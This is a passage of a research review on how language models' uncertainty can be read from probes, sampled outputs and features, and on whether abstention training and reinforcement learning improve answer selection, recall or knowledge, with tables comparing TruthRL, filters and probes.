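In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using ten datasets and comparing probes at different layers and tokens. The probes worked best at the tokens that spell out the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) also centres its analysis on these tokens.

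These are the AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models on three of the datasets. The first two rows give the best version of each method that uses only the model's outputs.

| Method | Mistral, TriviaQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Llama, Winobias | Mistral, maths | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token scores | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
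| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

On TriviaQA, moving Mistral's probe from the last token to the answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85, so a probe in the wrong place can easily miss a signal that is there. Kapoor and colleagues found that a probe on the last layer did poorly on open-ended questions unless the model's features also changed, but some of the uncertainty that seemed to require training may have been readable elsewhere in the model. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained reached 0.852 on TriviaQA, and Orgad and colleagues came close to that without changing any weights, though on different models.

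The probe's advantage over scores based on the model's outputs was smaller. For Llama on TriviaQA, the probe beat the best token score by only 0.04, so most of the information it used was already available in the outputs.

On Winobias, the outputs are little better than chance and the probe reaches 0.92 or 0.93, but this gap may be weaker evidence of hidden uncertainty than it looks. Winobias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide which person a pronoun refers to, and a model that does so will go wrong mainly on sentences that contradict the stereotype. A probe could therefore learn from the labels to recognise these sentences, much as the imaginary probe recognised founding years. The probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached 0.80 or more, which fits this explanation.

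A probe that has learned such shortcuts should fail on other kinds of question. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the other nine. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat the best token score, which needs no training. The probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts about trivia and films. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several separate kinds of truthfulness. Each probe may also have learned part of its skill from the labels. Either way, the part that carries over to other tasks is mostly visible in the outputs.

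Eusebi and colleagues looked for information in how a model reaches its answer by measuring the updates that each layer adds to the model's running internal state. They used eleven geometric measures, such as how sharply the direction changes from one layer to the next, and fed these to a linear probe along with the probability of the chosen option. They tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of 10,000 multiple-choice questions, and scored each method by its selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage.

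The probe did better than the option's probability in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. On questions about document summaries, it lowered the average risk by 10 to 21 percentage points. On MMLU, the set closest to factual recall, the improvement was at most 2.2 points for six of the nine models, and one of those six did slightly worse. The gains were generally largest where the option's probability performed poorly.

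Eusebi and colleagues also compare two MMLU predictions, one right and one wrong, to which Qwen2.5-14B gave a probability of about 97%. In the wrong one, the internal state pointed towards its final direction in the early layers, as if the model had settled on an answer too soon. This suggests that activations can contain information that the final probability leaves out. But each model and task needed its own probe, and in a preliminary test on datasets left out of training, the probe beat the option's probability in only some cases. The argument about labels also applies in full here.

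### Where known and unknown questions overlap

In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict from a model's hidden state whether its answer would be right. Far from the probe's decision boundary, the questions the model got right were cleanly separated from those it got wrong, but near the boundary the two groups overlapped heavily. The researchers call this overlap the gray zone and attribute it largely to noisy labels, which arise, for example, when the model guesses correctly by luck or a correct answer is marked wrong because of its format.

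They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B to abstain, using only the quarter of the remaining questions furthest from the boundary. Their main score combines how well a model answers the questions it could originally answer with how well it declines the others. With the probe applied at the end of the question, Llama scored 77.1 on TriviaQA, compared with 74.4 for their version of R-Tuning, which uses randomly chosen questions. Qwen scored 77.6, compared with 75.0.

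Cleaner examples help somewhat. But An and colleagues removed the gray-zone questions from the training data, not from the test, so the improvement doesn't show that the hidden state clearly indicates whether the model will answer those questions correctly. The overlap could equally mean that the hidden state contains little information about this. Labelling each question with the share of correct answers among many samples would help decide between these explanations, because it would remove most of the luck from the labels.

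### Tests that a topic reader would fail

One way around the problem of labels is to have a probe choose between several answers to the same question. The topic and difficulty are then the same for every answer, so a probe that has only learned which questions are hard has no basis for choosing.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and took the one that the probe rated most likely to be right. Accuracy improved on all three datasets. The improvement was small where the model was already mostly right, but it reached 30 to 40 points in some of the groups where the model was usually wrong or gave varying answers. Ordinary decoding does badly in those groups by definition, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Even so, a probe that read only the question could not have chosen between the answers.

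This result also complicates the claim that, without new facts, a model can only get better at choosing when to answer. Full-coverage accuracy rose with the weights unchanged because the probe picked out correct answers that the model could already produce but usually didn't.

Another test is to give the model more information while keeping the question the same. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned whole models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. This trained version of P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA for the 52-billion-parameter model. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%, although the model had been trained only on questions without added context.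 A predictor that had only learned that rodeo questions are hard would not have raised its estimate. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) on TriviaQA.

Labels still mattered a great deal. After training on TriviaQA alone, the same model's AUROC was 0.606 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and 0.687 on writing Python functions. Including those tasks in the training raised the figures to 0.853 and 0.881. Labels mattered less for arithmetic, where AUROC was 0.928 without them and 0.987 with them, perhaps because sums with longer numbers are obviously harder.

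Kadavath and colleagues also took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with different pretraining data, and trained each to predict both its own successes and the other's. The two models predicted A's successes equally well (0.863), but B predicted its own successes better than A did (0.872 compared with 0.846). If P(IK) relied mainly on information that only the model itself has about what it knows, the starting model should have mattered more. Most of the skill seems to come from the labels together with knowledge that both models share.

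### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect errors that change from one sample to the next, which they call confabulations. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a similar but wrong one. The researchers say the method doesn't help when a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time.

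Errors that a model repeats consistently can limit selective accuracy even when AUROC is high. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and always repeats its right answers when sampled again. Of its 40 wrong answers, it repeats 10 just as reliably and varies the other 30. Scoring answers by consistency ranks the right answer higher in 1,800 of the 2,400 pairs of right and wrong answers and ties in the other 600, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. But the 10 repeated errors score the same as the 60 right answers, so any threshold that keeps the right answers also keeps these errors. Selective accuracy therefore can't exceed 60/70, or 85.7%, regardless of the number of samples or the threshold.

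Orgad and colleagues sorted TriviaQA questions by how the model behaved over 30 samples, and trained probes to recognise each kind from a single answer. The probes were good at recognising questions that drew many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90 over the four models), but much worse at recognising questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). Similarly, Yax and colleagues found that, on medical topics outside its training, a model's learned confidence followed the consistency of its answers more closely than their accuracy.

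The experiment on choosing between answers had more encouraging results, with some of the largest gains on questions where Mistral usually repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. The activations apparently contained some sign that the rare answer was better. Comparing two answers to the same question may just be easier than giving every answer a score that is comparable across questions. The probe also can't choose the right answer if it never appears among the samples. If a model always repeats the same falsehood, it may simply have learned that falsehood, in which case there is no hidden uncertainty for training to expose.

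### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Checking whether a model recognises a name is a useful first step, although it might recognise the name without knowing the fact a question asks for. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

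They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, each active only occasionally. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones, across all four kinds of entity. One of the unknown-name features was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and on a misspelt "Michael Joordan".

Labels played only a small part in this. The autoencoders learned their features from ordinary text, with no information about which answers were right, and Ferrando and colleagues needed the labels only to pick out the relevant features. Picking one feature from even a million takes about 20 bits of information, far less than labels can supply when they are used to fit a probe with thousands of adjustable weights.

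The features also affected the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed the feature's direction from the weights, refusals became much rarer. They also strengthened ten random features to check that the changes were not just the result of disturbing the model. The boost was large, about twice the size of the model's normal activations. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

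Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had no chat training. Chat training therefore seems to have attached refusals to a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining. This comes close to demonstrating directly, at least for names, that calibrated abstention only exposes uncertainty the model already has.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism that makes not answering the default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks a question, and features for familiar names and known answers switch it off. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. If researchers artificially activate the known-answer features for Batkin, the model names a sport more or less at random.

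The same mechanism can produce a hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the familiar-name features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Familiarity with his name did not mean the model could name his papers. The mechanism is also not fully understood, since activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

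### Questions that have no answer

The evidence so far concerns questions that have an answer, which the model may or may not know. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether models notice that a question can't be answered as it stands, which is a different ability. For example, a model can't work out how much of a drug to give a dog if the dose is prescribed per kilogram and the user hasn't mentioned the dog's weight. AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, some lack necessary details, and others are about things that nobody knows.

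Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measured abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. A small Llama model classified the responses, and its labels matched those of human annotators 88% of the time. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. It was almost the same for Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

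Training models to reason made them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on maths and science, which such training targets. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate but left abstention the same or made it worse.

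The drop in recall could mean that the models lost some ability to recognise unanswerable questions. Recall alone isn't enough to establish this, because it also falls when a model becomes more willing to answer everything, as happened with TruthRL's two-level reward.

The models' reasoning suggests that some of the uncertainty remained. They often expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. When Kirichenko and colleagues also counted doubts expressed in the reasoning as abstentions, recall rose but precision fell, because the models also expressed doubt about questions that had an answer. s1.1, which had learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work, was especially prone to this.

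A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, without much loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this addresses a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. They may be right, since a model might be matching surface features of a question to the cases listed in the prompt. But a prompt doesn't change the weights, so if it makes a model abstain on more of the right questions without abstaining on many more of the wrong ones, the model could already distinguish many of the questions it should decline from those it should answer.

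These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Later results suggest that reasoning training need not cause the decline. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model, abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, though these questions test recall. Liang and colleagues included unanswerable questions in a small model's training, which made it abstain on such questions far more often. The model may have become better at recognizing them, more willing to abstain, or both.

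### Which sense fits which questions

On multiple-choice questions about facts, a base model's option probabilities already show most of its uncertainty, and even a probe trained on thousands of labels usually adds little. The same is true of short open-ended questions where a model's wrong answers vary, except that the uncertainty shows up across repeated samples. Abstention training on these questions could be useful and still add no information that the untrained model's outputs don't contain.

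The best evidence that uncertainty can be read from the base model comes from unfamiliar names. A feature in the base model identifies these names with almost no use of labels, and changing that feature changes whether the chat model answers. The evidence is weaker for unknown facts about familiar names, because the model then has to recognise that a particular fact is missing.

For pronouns, document summaries and many other tasks, probes do well only when trained on labels from the same task. They could be detecting the model's uncertainty, or they could have learned where models tend to fail. Having the probe choose between answers to the same question could distinguish these explanations, as it partly did for Orgad and colleagues.

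Some uncertainty may come only from training. The clearest candidate is the decision whether to attempt a maths problem, where Yang and colleagues got much better results by changing a model's weights than by training a separate probe or adapter. But this comparison depends on how good the probe was, and the TriviaQA results show that a probe can improve a lot by reading a different token.

Models often show doubt about unanswerable questions, but they also show too much doubt about answerable ones. When a model repeatedly makes the same error, its outputs show little sign of doubt and its activations only a weak one. The model might learn from labels to avoid some of these errors, but at least part of what it learned would then be new.

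## Where the gains from abstention training come from

A model trained to abstain can make fewer errors than a filtered one at the same coverage because it gives better answers or because it is better at choosing which ones to withhold. TruthRL rewards both, so its overall scores can't show which has happened. Zhang and colleagues worked out how much each contributes by tracking the outcome of every question.

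### Splitting the error rate in two

Suppose a model answers *N* questions and a share *r*₀ of its answers are wrong. After abstention training, or with a filter added, it answers only a share *c* of the questions. Training can correct a wrong answer or break a right one, and withholding a wrong answer removes an error. The number of errors left is therefore

errors at the start − (answers corrected − answers broken) − wrong answers withheld

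Withholding a right answer lowers coverage but removes no error, so it doesn't appear in the count. Dividing by *cN*, the number of questions the model still answers, gives the selective risk:

risk = *r*₀/*c* − *G* − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *D*

*G* is the net answering gain, the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of correct answers made wrong, as a share of the questions answered. *D* is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong. The first term is what the risk would be if every original error were still among the answers given. The factor (1 − *c*)/*c* converts *D* from a share of the withheld questions into a share of the answered ones.

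If the model with 60 right answers out of 100 withholds 30 answers, of which 25 are wrong, then *r*₀ is 0.4, *c* is 0.7 and *D* is 25/30. The first term is 57.1%, and withholding subtracts 35.7 points, which leaves a risk of 21.4%, or 15/70. If training also corrects five more answers than it breaks among the 70 given, *G* is 5/70 and the risk falls to 14.3%, or 10/70. A filter doesn't change any answers, so its *G* is always zero and it can't produce this second improvement.

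Two methods that start from the same model and answer the same share of questions have the same *r*₀ and the same *c*. Any difference in their risk must come from *G* or *D*.

### TruthRL against a filter

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The models had to answer from memory but could reason first. For each of the nine combinations, the researchers trained a model with TruthRL and measured its coverage. They then filtered the original model's answers, setting the threshold so that it answered the same number of questions. These are the averages over the nine combinations:

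| How the method chose what to withhold | Share of withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 59.47% |
| P(True) | 74.84% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.64% |
| TruthRL | 84.29% |

Withholding answers at random would score about 55%, because the published figures imply that about 55% of the original answers were wrong. Filtering by token probability barely beat that, and did slightly worse for the two Qwen models on PopQA. TruthRL did far better than the token-probability filter, but the semantic-entropy filter beat TruthRL in six of the nine combinations and never trailed it by as much as a point. Comparing TruthRL with token probability alone would therefore give the misleading impression that abstention training makes a model far better at spotting its own errors.

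Semantic entropy uses no correctness labels. TruthRL's training for Natural Questions and TriviaQA used 10,000 questions, with five graded responses to each question in each of eight passes through the data, or about 400,000 grades in total. Yet TruthRL was no better at selecting which answers to withhold than semantic entropy computed from ten samples of the original model. This is the strongest evidence so far that, on short factual questions, abstention training mostly gives the model a way to act on uncertainty that its outputs already showed.

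TruthRL still had the lower risk, because its net answering gain was positive in all nine combinations and averaged 5.07%. Wei and colleagues found small falls in right answers in the setting without documents, which is compatible with this gain because TruthRL also withholds some right answers. Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA shows how the two parts of the formula add up. The first term is the original error rate of 39.8% divided by TruthRL's coverage of 72.7%, which gives 54.7%.

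| Method | Points removed by withholding | Points removed by better answers | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability filter | 16.4 | 0 | 38.3% |
| P(True) filter | 28.3 | 0 | 26.4% |
| Semantic entropy filter | 32.6 | 0 | 22.1% |
| TruthRL | 32.4 | 6.1 | 16.2% |

The grading is unlikely to have caused this gap. The language model used as a grader disagreed with human annotators on 27 of 300 responses, and 25 of those were correct answers that it marked wrong. This error was about equally common for the original and trained models. Zhang and colleagues also excluded every question on which any compared method produced an unusable response. Most of these failures came from the original models, so better formatting can't explain much of the gain either.

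The formula is exact, but its two parts don't fully match "answers better" and "chooses better", because *D* is calculated only from the original answers. Suppose training corrects ten of the 100 answers and breaks ten others, so the model would still get 60 right if it had to answer everything. Now suppose it withholds the ten answers that training broke and 20 others that are still wrong. It then gives 70 answers with 10 errors, and the formula yields a net answering gain of 10/70 and a mediocre *D* of 20/30. Yet the model is no better at answering than before, and all 30 answers it withholds are wrong.

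Some of TruthRL's 5.07% could have come about this way, and Zhang and colleagues did not check by making the TruthRL models answer every question. They measured full-coverage accuracy for models trained without any reward for abstaining, and it rose in all nine combinations, by 2.4 to 5.9 points. Reinforcement learning on these questions therefore improves the answers, though we can't tell exactly how much in TruthRL's case.

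### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If TruthRL beats a good filter because its answers are better, a developer could train a model for accuracy alone and add the filter later. Zhang and colleagues tried this. Their reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and the prompt offered no option to abstain. After training, they filtered the model's answers with either semantic entropy or a probe refitted to the trained model.

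They compared the results with R-Tuning, TruthRL and the newer UCPO, which recalculates the value of an abstention during training. Each row shows the average risk at the coverage of the method in the first column.

| Method that sets the coverage | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Accuracy-trained, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
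| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO made more errors than a filter on a model that nobody had trained to abstain. Only TruthRL improved on the filter.

Accuracy training lowered the filtered model's risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average. These comparisons are much weaker evidence than 90 separate experiments, because they come from only nine trained models, each tested with two filters at five levels of coverage. Risk fell in all 45 comparisons that used the probe. The nine exceptions all used semantic entropy, and in some of them risk rose sharply. When Qwen2.5 answered only 14.7% of Natural Questions, its risk with semantic entropy was 19.8% before accuracy training and 36.9% after.

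Accuracy training can evidently weaken a model's confidence signals. For Llama on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, it substantially lowered the AUROC of all three label-free scores, while the refitted probe held fairly steady. A toy experiment suggests a reason. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest but sometimes the player needs another tool. In one version, an ideal player whose key had failed twice would be 57% sure that the other tool was needed. The models gave that tool 56% of their probability before reinforcement learning and 77% afterward. The reward depended on choosing well, not on keeping probabilities that matched the evidence.

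If the same thing happens with factual questions, a trained model's ten samples will agree more often even when the model has little relevant information, and a semantic entropy check will classify those answers as reliable. A probe uses the model's activations instead, and researchers can refit it after training if they have answers graded for correctness.

The comparison with TruthRL is closer than the headline result suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, which gives 27 comparisons. Accuracy training followed by a probe had the lower risk in 17 of them, and its mean risk was 1.5 points lower. It had the lower risk in all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, by an average of 5.1 points, but in only 8 of 18 on the other two models, where its mean risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. With semantic entropy instead of a probe, the overall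 advantage was only 0.2 points. I would call the probe results a draw on two models and a clear win on the third, which is still notable for a method that never teaches the model to abstain.

There are also hints that abstention training adds something when a model answers few questions. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL to withhold some of the answers that TruthRL still gave. At low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination was competitive with accuracy training plus a probe, and sometimes better, but it did worse near TruthRL's own coverage. Moon cites a 2025 experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for a particular penalty beat an external threshold when that penalty was high, which is when a model should answer the fewest questions.

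The filter's threshold also remains adjustable, whereas changing TruthRL's reward gives little control over coverage. In a separate test on Qwen2.5, Zhang and colleagues raised TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −1, the reward for an error, to −0.9. At −0.9, a model should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Coverage dropped abruptly on all three datasets, and raising the reward further made little difference.

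### New facts or better recall

When a model corrects an answer, it may have learned the fact during training, or it may have already stored the fact but failed to produce it. Learning seems unlikely when the test asks about facts that were not in the training data, since such facts are mostly arbitrary, like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues analyse.

The training and test questions do overlap a little, however. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same laboratory, used the same three datasets and training sets of the same size. It found that 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions asked for a fact that also appeared in its training questions, and it removed those test questions. Zhang and colleagues list the full 3,610 as their test set, so their answering gains may include a few facts that the models learned in training.

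Yang, Zang and colleagues trained three models by reinforcement learning with the repeated facts removed. The models answered without reasoning first, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives full-coverage accuracy before and after training.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% → 46.4% | 63.5% → 69.9% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
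| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8% → 36.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4% → 34.1% | 49.4% → 59.9% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

These are large gains on facts that the training never mentioned. Fine-tuning on the reference answers, which does show the model new facts, raised accuracy on Natural Questions by less than three points at best. It taught the models the training answers but didn't help them with other questions. Reinforcement learning didn't help on SimpleQA either, where the models knew almost nothing before training. This pattern would result from better recall of stored facts, not from learning new ones.

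The gains are also much larger than the 2.4 to 5.9 points that Zhang and colleagues found. Their models reasoned before answering, which may already have recovered some of the same facts.

### Whether the answer was already among the samples

Researchers can check more directly by sampling many answers to the same question from the original model. If the right answer is among them, the model could already produce it, and training has only made it more likely.

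Yang, Zang and colleagues drew 128 samples per question from each original model. They then counted how many Natural Questions items the trained model got right among those the original model got wrong when it gave its most likely answer. The trained model correctly answered 6% to 13% of these questions when the right answer had never appeared in the samples, about 52% when it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% when it had appeared at least 65 times.

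Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right. With one or two samples, the trained models did as well as the original models did with 16 or 32. When both had 256 samples, the gap between them was much smaller. If training had added many new facts, the trained models should have kept their lead, because the original models could produce those facts only by luck, however many samples they drew.

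A model can pass this test by luck. If it has a 2% chance of giving the right answer each time, the chance that it does so at least once in 128 samples is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. That 2% could reflect a weak memory of the answer, but a model that has learned only the 50-year period in which a studio opened, and picks a year from it at random, would also be right 2% of the time. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models (2026)* warns that very large values of *k* give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a right answer by accident, and its evaluation stops at 32 samples.

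The test can also miss facts that a model has stored. If the chance of a right answer is 0.5% per sample, there is a 53% chance that 128 samples will contain none. In *Inside-Out* (2025), the right answer did not appear among a model's samples in 64% of cases on average. When the researchers added it to the candidates by hand, their probe scored higher at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so the activations contained some information about right answers that the model had not produced.

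For this reason, I find the repair rates more convincing than the pass@*k* curves. When the right answer makes up about 10% of the model's answers, the model usually gives some wrong answer more often. Making the model more decisive would promote that wrong answer, and a majority vote over 32 samples indeed barely improved accuracy. Yet training made the right answer the model's top answer in about half of these cases, on questions it had never rewarded. Training must have used something in the model that separates right answers from wrong ones.

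That complicates the split between answering and choosing. If a model gets better at picking among its own candidate answers, the improvement appears as a net answering gain in Zhang and colleagues' formula, although the model has learned a form of discrimination. Orgad and colleagues did something similar without changing the model when they used a probe to pick the best of 30 samples. So even if abstention training helps mainly because the answers improve, it may still draw on information the model already had.

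### How training reaches facts that never came up

In 6% to 13% of repairs, the right answer had never appeared before. It is more likely that the model learned a more general way to retrieve what it had stored than that it gained new knowledge, because the training questions asked about other facts.

The training data offers some support for this. Yang, Zang and colleagues trained separate models on easy and hard questions, using equal numbers of each. Questions whose right answer had never appeared in 128 samples made up about 18% of the full training data, but a model trained on them alone achieved 83% of the full gain. A model trained on questions the original model usually got right achieved 31%. The researchers' explanation is that right answers to the hard questions occasionally turn up during training, and reinforcement then makes them more common.

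But each question gets only about 40 attempts in training, so many of these answers would never turn up unless progress on some questions helped with others. The puzzle games show that such transfer is possible. In one run, a model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general rule from its successes on other obstacles: try the other tool after the usual one fails. Nobody has yet identified the equivalent rule for recalling facts, and a puzzle with nine such rules is much simpler than a language model's memory.

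Part of the improvement may come from wording answers as expected rather than from better recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. Its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 63.6% when answers had to match a reference exactly, but only from 60.1% to 70.0% when another model first extracted the answer from each response and the matching was more lenient. Most of the 27-point gain in exact matches therefore reflects answers in the expected wording. The model also improved by 4 points on Natural Questions, which it had not trained on, but its gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

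Ma and Hewitt looked at questions that only the trained model got right and found that it often reasoned no more deeply than before training but stated the right answer sooner. They say the model sometimes seems to guess more accurately after brief reasoning, and they see better calibration and better reasoning as points on a spectrum.

### What reasoning can recover

Turning reasoning on changes what a model can produce without changing its weights, so it offers another way to test for stored facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, drawing up to 100 samples per question. Most questions asked for a single fact and needed no working out. Reasoning raised pass@*k* throughout, nearly doubling it in some cases, and the gap often widened as the number of samples grew.

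When Yang, Zang and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, extra samples let the original model catch up. Direct answering did not catch up with extra samples here, so reasoning seems to reach facts that direct answering almost never produces. A fact missing from 100 direct answers may therefore still be in the model.

Gekhman and colleagues found two ways that reasoning helps a model recall facts. The first is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a verified subset of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The second is that stating related facts helps the model recall the right one. The model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but succeeded after listing the earlier kings. This can backfire if the related facts are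 false. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of responses were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared responses to the same question.

More reasoning doesn't keep adding to what a model knows. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 models reasoned and found that accuracy did not rise consistently for most of them. Longer reasoning often changed whether a model answered at all. On SimpleQA, 93% of the errors that Grok-3 mini stopped making when it reasoned for longer became abstentions, and 7% became correct answers. With gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors at high effort were on questions it had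 declined at lower effort.

Zhao and colleagues also argue, correctly, that a fixed model can't gain information about an arbitrary fact by reasoning about it. But this limits only what the model contains. A second attempt can still find something the first one missed, and they accept that turning reasoning on can help even where extending it does not.

### Larger models and other tasks

The evidence that a filter can match abstention training comes from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Each trained model was also tested on questions from the same dataset as its training questions, which is the easiest case for both approaches.

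Yang, Zang and colleagues repeated their experiment on Natural Questions with four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points at every size. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for it in reverse. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98%, but failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning.

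When they used reasoning, the models built for it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20% of those they hadn't stored. The largest models may therefore have stored most of what Wikipedia contains but still fail to recall a good deal of it. The definitions favor this conclusion. One success is enough for a fact to count as stored, and a model that can name the band that first played at a club, but not the club where the band first played, counts as having a recall failure. A preceding passage can also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to screen out facts that were easy to infer.

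In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so they didn't have to guess what the model had stored. For rare facts in that data, a probe on the model's activations scored 84%, while the model answered 54% of multiple-choice questions correctly. This gap narrowed in larger models. The two figures measure different things, so the difference between them isn't the share of facts that the model knows but can't express. The result still supports the idea that a model may have stored a fact about an obscure subject even when it answers wrongly.

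Zhang and colleagues did not test questions that come with documents, so none of this applies directly to that setting, where TruthRL gave Llama its clearest rise in correct answers.

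## What a rise in selective accuracy shows about capability

Researchers with access to a model can sample it, filter its answers or force it to answer. Readers of a leaderboard or a product announcement often see only the share of questions the model answered and the share of those answers that were right. How much can they infer from these figures about how many questions the model could answer correctly?

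### The range that two figures leave open

Suppose a model has coverage *c* and selective accuracy *s*. It then answers a share *cs* of all questions correctly and abstains on a share 1 − *c*. If it had to answer those too, it might get none or all of them right. Its full-coverage accuracy can therefore be anywhere from *cs* to *cs* + (1 − *c*), assuming it would keep the answers it already gives.

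In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy could have a full-coverage accuracy, meaning its accuracy if it answered every question, of anywhere from 4.95% to 99.95%. For the model that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, the range is 72% to 92%. The width of the range, 1 − *c*, depends only on the coverage *c*. A selective accuracy of 99% is compatible with almost any full-coverage accuracy, so on its own it doesn't show how much knowledge a model has.

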